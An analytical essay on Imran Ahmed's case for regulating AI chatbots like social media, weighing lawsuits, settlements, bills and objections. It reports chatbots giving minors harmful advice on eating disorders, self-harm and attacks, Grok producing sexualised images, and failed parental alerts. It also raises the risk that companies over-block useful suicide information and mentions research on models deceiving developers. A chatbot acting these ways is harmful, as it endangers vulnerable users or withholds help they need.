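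Avoiding Section 230 by suing over design may also be harder with chatbots. Kuhl could tell the jury to ignore content because autoplay works the same way whatever the video shows. When a chatbot explains how to hide an eating disorder, the danger is in what it says. Plaintiffs can still sue over features such as flattery and simulated emotion, but many will have to persuade a court that the company is responsible for the chatbot's answer.

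Meta's settlement with the states is a much larger change. On 26 August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to about $18 billion over ten years and to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, without admitting wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff and that a court can enforce the terms. The judge entered the agreement the same day, according to the Daily Journal, and claims by individuals and school districts continue.

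Meta's $17.1B settlement comes close to Ahmed's framework, with an auditor to get the information, public officials to receive it and a very large payment. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Leading Expert on Social Media Harms Reacts to $17.1B Meta Settlement* (2026), he called the settlement "a genuine victory" but also "a static list of fixes" to existing products, which would not cover whatever Meta released next, "including AI". He still asked Congress to reform Section 230 and set standards.

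He also said that the payments came to less than 1% of Meta's revenue each year, which is correct: a tenth of $17.1 billion is about 0.85% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The guaranteed share is only around 0.6%, because about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes and payments (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*). A single fine of 10% of revenue would be about $20 billion. Social media companies no longer escape liability altogether, but Ahmed can reasonably doubt that the payments are large enough to change how they design their next product.

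### Britain and the EU

Britain already has the regulator Ahmed asked for. Its Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand information from companies and fine them. Ahmed says he was the first witness before the parliamentary committee that examined the bill in 2021, and he told KPBS that CCDH had persuaded British and EU lawmakers to act. His testimony shows he took part in the British debate, but not that the law would have been different without him.

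In PoliticsHome's *British Campaigner Threatened With US Deportation* (2026), a January interview, Ahmed called Ofcom "entirely cowardly" and complained that it had opened 21 investigations into 69 websites, none of them a major platform. By then Ofcom had begun a formal investigation of X over Grok's sexualised images, and Ahmed credited CCDH's campaigning with helping to force that investigation. The government was also bringing into force a criminal offence of creating intimate images of adults without their consent. Ahmed still wanted "clear rules on chatbots".

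If Ahmed's account of Britain's regulator, Ofcom, is fair, his framework has a gap. A regulator can have the power to demand information and impose fines and still do very little. Deadlines for its decisions would help, as would a right for injured people to sue without waiting for the regulator to act.

The European Commission has now designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's platform law. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) discussed the decision at a September webinar, *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2026), but does not claim any part in it. Designation gives a company four months to start meeting the Act's strictest duties, which include assessing and reducing serious risks, paying for independent audits and giving approved researchers access to data. The company must also assess risks before adding a feature likely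 to have a critical effect on those risks. This is fairly close to what Ahmed wants companies to do before launch, and it doesn't require deciding whether ChatGPT is an author.

### The American bills

In the US, Ahmed testified to New York City Council in support of AI safety measures, but CCDH's account, reprinted by Newsroom America, does not name a specific bill. The council had already passed a package called the GUARD Act in November 2025, but New York City Council (2025) describes it as oversight of the city's own use of AI. It is unrelated to the US Senate's GUARD Act, which concerns children and chatbots.

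Tulfo and Liu count 464 state bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care. CCDH is most clearly involved in the campaign against Section 230. *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier* (Worcester, 2026) reports that Sarah O'Quinn, a CCDH staff member, spoke in February 2026 at an event for a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham that would end Section 230 immunity. CCDH has also joined a coalition that opposes any federal law broadly overriding state AI laws, arguing that such a law would give AI companies a new shield.

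| Measure | Main provisions | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Age checks; no AI companions for minors; criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots give minors sexually explicit content | Passed the Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026; awaiting a full Senate vote in June |
| CHATBOT Act | Parental consent and controls for minors' use of chatbots | Before Congress in June 2026 |
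| KIDS Act | Several child safety measures, including a ban on chatbots claiming to be licensed professionals | Before Congress in June 2026 |
| Durbin–Graham bill | End of Section 230 two years after enactment | In the Senate Commerce Committee in February 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Disclosure that a chatbot is not human; a response to signs of suicidal thoughts; filters on sexual content for minors | In force since 1 January 2026 |

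Ending Section 230 looks unlikely. Senators from both parties largely rejected the idea at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in March, according to Lima-Strong (2026). Narrower rules for children have advanced faster, but they omit much of Ahmed's framework. For example, a chatbot could check users' ages and disclose that it is a machine, but still help an adult plan an attack.

### Objections to liability

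The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2024), argues that the creator of a model cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it, just as the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor cannot. Howard would regulate high-risk uses of AI, such as those in healthcare and criminal justice, rather than the development of models.

Ahmed answers that every other industry has to make its products safe. That answer is inadequate, because a carmaker does not pay for every crash. A better reply, which Ahmed does not make, is that liability need not require a company to prevent all misuse, since a court can ask whether it took reasonable precautions against dangers it could foresee. OpenAI also runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can build it to refuse a request, whereas the maker of a word processor normally has no part in what a customer types. Howard's objection is much stronger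 when a developer publishes a model for others to run, because the developer may have no control over it afterwards.

Howard also warns that liability would leave general-purpose models to big businesses with well-funded legal teams. Ahmed said in his 2023 speech that his demands would not stop companies making "lots and lots of money", but this is reassuring mainly to companies that already make that much. A $2 million bill for testing and lawyers would take 0.02% of revenue from a company with $10 billion, but 40% from one with $5 million. Setting fines as a share of revenue avoids part of the problem but doesn't reduce these fixed costs.

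Lawmakers could deal with those costs by giving the heaviest duties to the largest services, as the DSA does. But a small company's chatbot could then face fewer checks even if it were dangerous. Damages would still give that company a reason to be careful, provided it had enough money or insurance to pay them.

### Objections on privacy and access

Some proposed safeguards could harm the children they are meant to protect. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the CHATBOT Act would make companies offer parents a "family account" with a full record of a teenager's conversations. A teenager who wants to ask about abuse at home might reasonably stay silent if a parent could read the question. Hackers and litigants would also want those records. The bill would also extend to 17-year-olds the parental consent system Congress created for children under 13. The EFF expects companies to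 demand identity documents or face scans to avoid liability, though the bill does not formally require age checks.

Aden Hizkias of Chamber of Progress makes a related complaint that the Senate's GUARD Act defines chatbots broadly enough to keep children away from AI tutors and language-learning tools.

These are good objections to particular bills, but Ahmed's four demands do not require companies to know a user's age or store conversations for parents. A company can refuse to help anyone plan a school shooting without doing either. Where age matters, as with advice on alcohol, it could be cautious when it is unsure of the user's age. It could also alert parents to a suicidal crisis without giving them every transcript. CCDH's criticism of missing alerts in ChatGPT is consistent with that narrower approach, but Ahmed has not made this reply to the objections himself. An alert can also be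 dangerous if the parent is the source of the trouble, so a safe system would sometimes need to contact someone else.

The EFF would rather see regulators enforce existing laws against deception and the misuse of children's data. The October suits against OpenAI do much of this without creating a new system for monitoring teenagers. But they came almost four years after ChatGPT's release, and Ahmed argues for acting before launch because of delays like that.

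## Does the comparison with social media hold?

Ahmed's comparison is fairly accurate about how AI companies release products, but less accurate about how they make money. Chatbots also differ from social media in where the harmful material comes from, but that difference mostly helps his case. The comparison is weakest on outside pressure, which AI companies have faced much sooner than social media companies did.

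### Speed of release

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shares Ahmed's concern about speed. In Athens in September 2025, he said that he did not subscribe to "move fast and break things" for a technology as transformative as AI. He wanted developers to understand their systems as well as they could before deploying them very widely, according to the Greek Prime Minister's office's transcript, *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis' conversation with Demis Hassabis* (2025). When the moderator raised the suicide of a young person who had used a chatbot as a therapist and friend, Hassabis replied that "we should learn the lessons from social media", where products came out before anyone understood their wider effects.

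That is very close to Ahmed's diagnosis, but Google's chatbot, Gemini, was one of the eight that did badly in "Killer Apps" six months later. Hassabis may sincerely want caution and still face competitors who will not wait for Google. City AM's *AI regulation needs to be smarter in the UK, urges Deepmind boss* reports that he has also called for "smart regulation", which would make more sense if one company's caution were not enough.

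AI products can reach the public faster than the early social networks did. Facebook opened at one university in 2004 and admitted the general public in 2006, whereas OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the public from its first day. This supports Ahmed's argument, because a company has less time to notice a problem while its audience is small. But AI companies can fix problems quickly. OpenAI updated GPT-5 about eight weeks after launch. However, a company has to establish again that each new model is safe.

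Delaying a chatbot's release could also do harm by leaving some people without help, and Ahmed says little about this. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes many of the restrictions lawmakers have proposed for chatbots. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) says that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans, and that chatbots could fill some of the gap if people can use them safely and effectively. But a company needs to test its chatbot to find out whether it would help people or make them worse.

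### The commercial incentive

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders compared AI with social media in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, a 2024 essay on Schneier on Security. They named five features of social media that had harmed society and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. Advertising leads a platform to value engagement above everything else, and targeting the ads leads it to collect ever more information about its users. They thought advertising inside a chatbot could be worse, because a user cannot easily tell whether the chatbot recommended a product on merit or because the seller paid.

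This explains the incentive better than Ahmed's account, which is mostly about the race to release. It also shows that the parallel is weaker for paid chatbots. An advertising-funded feed earns more the longer people scroll. A chatbot subscriber who pays $20 a month and asks 1,000 questions brings in no more than one who asks 100, and costs more to serve. The company still wants people to keep subscribing, so it has a reason to make the chatbot hard to give up, but it gains much less than a feed does from each extra hour of use. A free chatbot with advertisements would have nearly the same incentives as a feed.

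Companion apps come closest to what Ahmed describes. Even ITIF, which wants legislators to drop the "addiction" narrative, objects to companions that become "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user doesn't log in every day. It also warns about chatbots that make children talk for a set time to unlock rewards. ITIF wants platforms to give parents controls over such features. Ahmed could reasonably ask why companies should be free to build them for children at all.

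Lock-in works differently in the two industries. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but a chatbot is just as useful to someone whose friends all use another one. Schneier and Sanders expected AI companies to hold on to users through personalisation, since an assistant that has stored details of someone's life is hard to replace, and through emotional attachment. A new user can still leave fairly easily. This is a reason to be less pessimistic than Ahmed, because a company with a safer chatbot could win customers from its competitors if parents can tell which one is safer. CCDH's comparisons help parents do that, but they will help less with a lonely teenager who already treats a chatbot as a friend.

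The two accounts also conflict over remedies. Schneier and Sanders call antitrust law the government's biggest point of leverage, because dominant companies can get away with treating people badly. Ahmed blames competitive pressure for careless releases, and breaking up the largest companies might add to that pressure. The two views are compatible if companies have to compete on safety as well as on speed and features. That would require reliable information about failures and some penalty for them.

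### Where the harmful material comes from

Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist at Florida Atlantic University, argues in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (2026) that lawmakers are applying the wrong model to chatbots. Hinduja says that for thirty years online child safety has rested on the question "Who is talking to your child?" On social media the danger is another person, such as a predator or a bully, but a child using a general-purpose AI assistant isn't talking to a person.

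Hinduja does not say that chatbots are safe. In a national survey that he and Justin Patchin published in 2026, nearly half of the teenagers who used conversational chatbots reported at least one harmful experience. The survey counted misinformation as well as encouragement of self-harm as harmful, so the figure is a poor measure of how many teenagers were in danger.

He is right about the difference, but it gives companies more responsibility, because an AI company cannot blame another user for what its chatbot writes. A single product can also create a large amount of material. CCDH's *We will not be silenced* (2026) estimates that Grok produced three million sexualised images within 11 days, or about 270,000 a day.

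Hinduja's objection is stronger against particular rules. Denver's public schools blocked ChatGPT partly because a new group-chat feature might lead to cyberbullying, so students lost a study tool over a fear about social media. The Senate's GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions, has a similar problem. Under the amended bill, a chatbot can count as a companion if it shows persistent affection or if the user makes emotional disclosures, so a homework assistant could fall under the ban because a teenager told it she had a bad day. Hinduja expects some teenagers to respond to bans by using offshore services or running models on their own devices, where nobody would notice a crisis.

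Yet much of what he wants resembles Ahmed's framework. He supports liability for AI systems that push minors towards self-harm, independent audits with consequences for failure, and access to data for outside researchers. He also wants companies to test how well their safeguards work in long conversations, which CCDH's fixed lists of prompts do not measure well.

Hinduja would reserve the strongest measures for companion apps, but his own main example shows how hard it is to separate them from other chatbots. Adam Raine reportedly began by talking to ChatGPT about homework and came to confide in it over several months. Hinduja concludes that the law should cover what a system does deep into a conversation, regardless of its app store category. This seems better than a rule based on the type of app.

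ITIF also calls social media and chatbots "vastly different", but its main complaint is that age checks and vague definitions of harm were bad rules for social media too. If they were, the difference between the technologies matters little. ITIF's objection to a general "duty of care" is more serious for Ahmed. A company that cannot tell what counts as harm may block anything risky, including useful information about suicide or eating disorders. The demand in CCDH's petition to "put public safety first" invites the same overreaction.

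ITIF supports a version of safety by design where the standard is clear. It praises a Utah law that requires licensed therapists to help develop and review mental-health chatbots, with testing to ensure that the chatbots pose no more risk than a human therapist. That comparison gives developers something definite to measure. An equivalent standard would be harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot, which has no single profession to be compared with.

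### Response to outside pressure

Schneier and Sanders wrote in 2024 that social media remained largely unregulated in the US, even after years of studies and scandals. Legislators have moved faster on chatbots. ITIF counted nearly 100 state bills specifically about them by August 2026, and the House of Representatives passed the KIDS Act that June. These bills may never become law, but Congress did nothing comparable about Facebook in its first four years.

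The comparison with social media is probably part of the reason. Hinduja says that many policymakers wish they had governed social media differently and now see AI as the next case. Schneier and Sanders had said that the one big difference between the two industries is that with AI, "it's not too late". If Ahmed's warning persuades lawmakers to act, the failure he warns about may not happen, but he would not have been wrong to warn them.

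His premise that companies will not regulate themselves needs to be tested separately, and several events in 2026 make that possible. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

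No law compels the six companies, but they made the commitments with the president and a White House task force set the deadlines, so the agreement is poor evidence of companies regulating themselves. It also leaves out many of the products that worry Ahmed. Only four of the ten chatbots in "Killer Apps" come from the six companies. The others include Perplexity and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. For the chatbots the agreement covers, much depends on the standards, because an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without checking what its chatbot tells a child with an eating disorder.

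OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it agreed to let four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. This partly meets Ahmed's complaint that companies assess themselves. But each group works within an agreed scope, and Apollo Research and METR are best known for studying whether advanced models deceive their developers or could act dangerously on their own. Those risks are important but largely different from the risk of bad advice to a depressed 13-year-old. OpenAI also made the agreements after nine states had sued it, so nobody can say whether it would have made them without pressure.

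Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is the best counterexample to Ahmed's premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend), and said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it improves its filters against misuse. This pause is close to making safety a condition of release, as CCDH has demanded since 2023, and better filters could plausibly stop some of the violent requests that CCDH tests.

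If Ahmed attributed every such decision to outside pressure, no evidence could count against his argument. Anthropic acted before any reported disaster and accepted a delay that its competitors had not. But its chatbot was already the most cautious in "Killer Apps", so its restraint shows little about Perplexity or Meta.

Companies have also made promises about everyday harms. ITIF, which favours industry standards, cites Meta's rule that teenagers need a parent's approval to talk to its AI characters, and OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages. These measures are much closer to Ahmed's concerns than an audit of internal controls. ChatGPT's parental alerts were too, but they failed to arrive in tests by both CCDH and Common Sense Media. The evidence from 2026 suggests that some AI companies do restrain themselves, but that the public cannot rely on a promise until somebody outside the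 company has checked it.

### Attacks on Ahmed and CCDH

Hassabis, Schneier and Sanders, Hinduja and ITIF all address the general comparison without presenting their arguments as replies to Ahmed. Opponents who have targeted him or CCDH by name include Meta, X and the US State Department, and their main disputes with him concern social media.

Meta disputed CCDH's 2021 figure for the twelve anti-vaccine campaigners and complained that CCDH had not clearly explained how it surveyed the posts. Meta reported that the twelve received 0.05% of all views of vaccine content. If they had also received 65% of the views of anti-vaccine content, that content would have made up only about 0.08% of all vaccine views (0.05 ÷ 0.65). This is low enough to suggest that CCDH's sample exaggerated the campaigners' share, or that the two sides were measuring different things. Meta nevertheless said that it had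 removed or penalised vaccine misinformation linked to each of the twelve.

The dispute is a good reason to check how CCDH chose its samples before relying on its percentages, including those from its chatbot tests. It also supports Ahmed's case for transparency, because only Meta could count the views.

In June 2023 CCDH said that X, formerly Twitter, failed to act on 99% of hate posted by paying subscribers. X sued the following month, accusing CCDH of falsely claiming that statistics showed the site was overwhelmed by harmful content. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X's appeal was still pending in December 2025, according to JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025). The dismissal was a victory for CCDH's freedom to publish,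 but it does not establish that the 99% figure was accurate.

Other critics, on both the left and the right, question CCDH's motives. In *The Fraud*, Paul Holden writes that CCDH grew with resources from Labour Together, which he describes as an effort to replace Jeremy Corbyn as Labour leader, and that CCDH concentrated on left-wing media that supported Corbyn. In 2023 the Republican congressman Jim Jordan demanded documents to find out whether the US government had colluded with groups such as CCDH to censor speech. CCDH denied receiving any US government money. A political motive could affect which targets CCDH chooses, which is a reason to look for cases it left out, but it cannot change what ChatGPT wrote in response to a prompt.

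The State Department's attack had far greater consequences for Ahmed. In December 2025 it imposed visa bans on him and four other Europeans, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organised efforts to "coerce American platforms to censor" views they opposed. The Express Tribune reported that Rubio also determined that their presence could have serious foreign policy consequences, which he said made them deportable. Ahmed was already a permanent US resident, and his wife and child are US citizens.

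Ahmed sued the government, arguing that it was violating his rights to free speech and due process. His complaint called its actions part of a series of "unjustifiable assaults on the First Amendment", according to NewsNation's *Judge blocks deportation of UK man targeted by Trump administration*. A judge quickly issued a temporary order barring his arrest. In July 2026 another judge blocked the wider policy of deporting foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech and denying them visas.

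On 8 September Judge Loretta Preska dismissed Ahmed's own case on jurisdictional grounds. She said he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeal ruling prevented her from hearing the claims (Singh and Raymond (2026), in *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). She was probably referring to a July ruling by the federal appeals court in New York, which held that pro-Palestinian activist Mohsen Mahdawi's challenge to his detention belonged in immigration court (Sundaram (2026), in *Appeals court overturns ruling releasing ex-Columbia student activist from ICE detention*).

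Preska left the order protecting Ahmed in place for five business days so that he could appeal, and CCDH asked her to extend it. She remarked that Rubio, "without a hint of irony", had made Ahmed deportable for his advocacy, supposedly to protect freedom of expression. Ahmed made the same complaint and said that "transparency and accountability are not censorship".

His First Amendment reply is a strong answer to the attempt to deport him. A campaign group can embarrass a company or persuade its advertisers to leave, but it has no power to punish the company, whereas the government can detain Ahmed. But the reply does not settle whether the laws he wants would restrict speech. CCDH has campaigned for platforms to remove people and for advertisers to abandon publications, and a regulator that can fine platforms could press them much harder to take down lawful posts.

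That objection is weaker for most of what Ahmed asks of AI companies. A chatbot that refuses to plan a school shooting or write a child's suicide note doesn't remove anyone's post, though the refusal can still deprive a user of information. Political answers would be harder to regulate fairly. If a government fined companies for chatbot "misinformation", officials would have to decide which answers about elections or vaccines were false, which would revive the argument over censorship.
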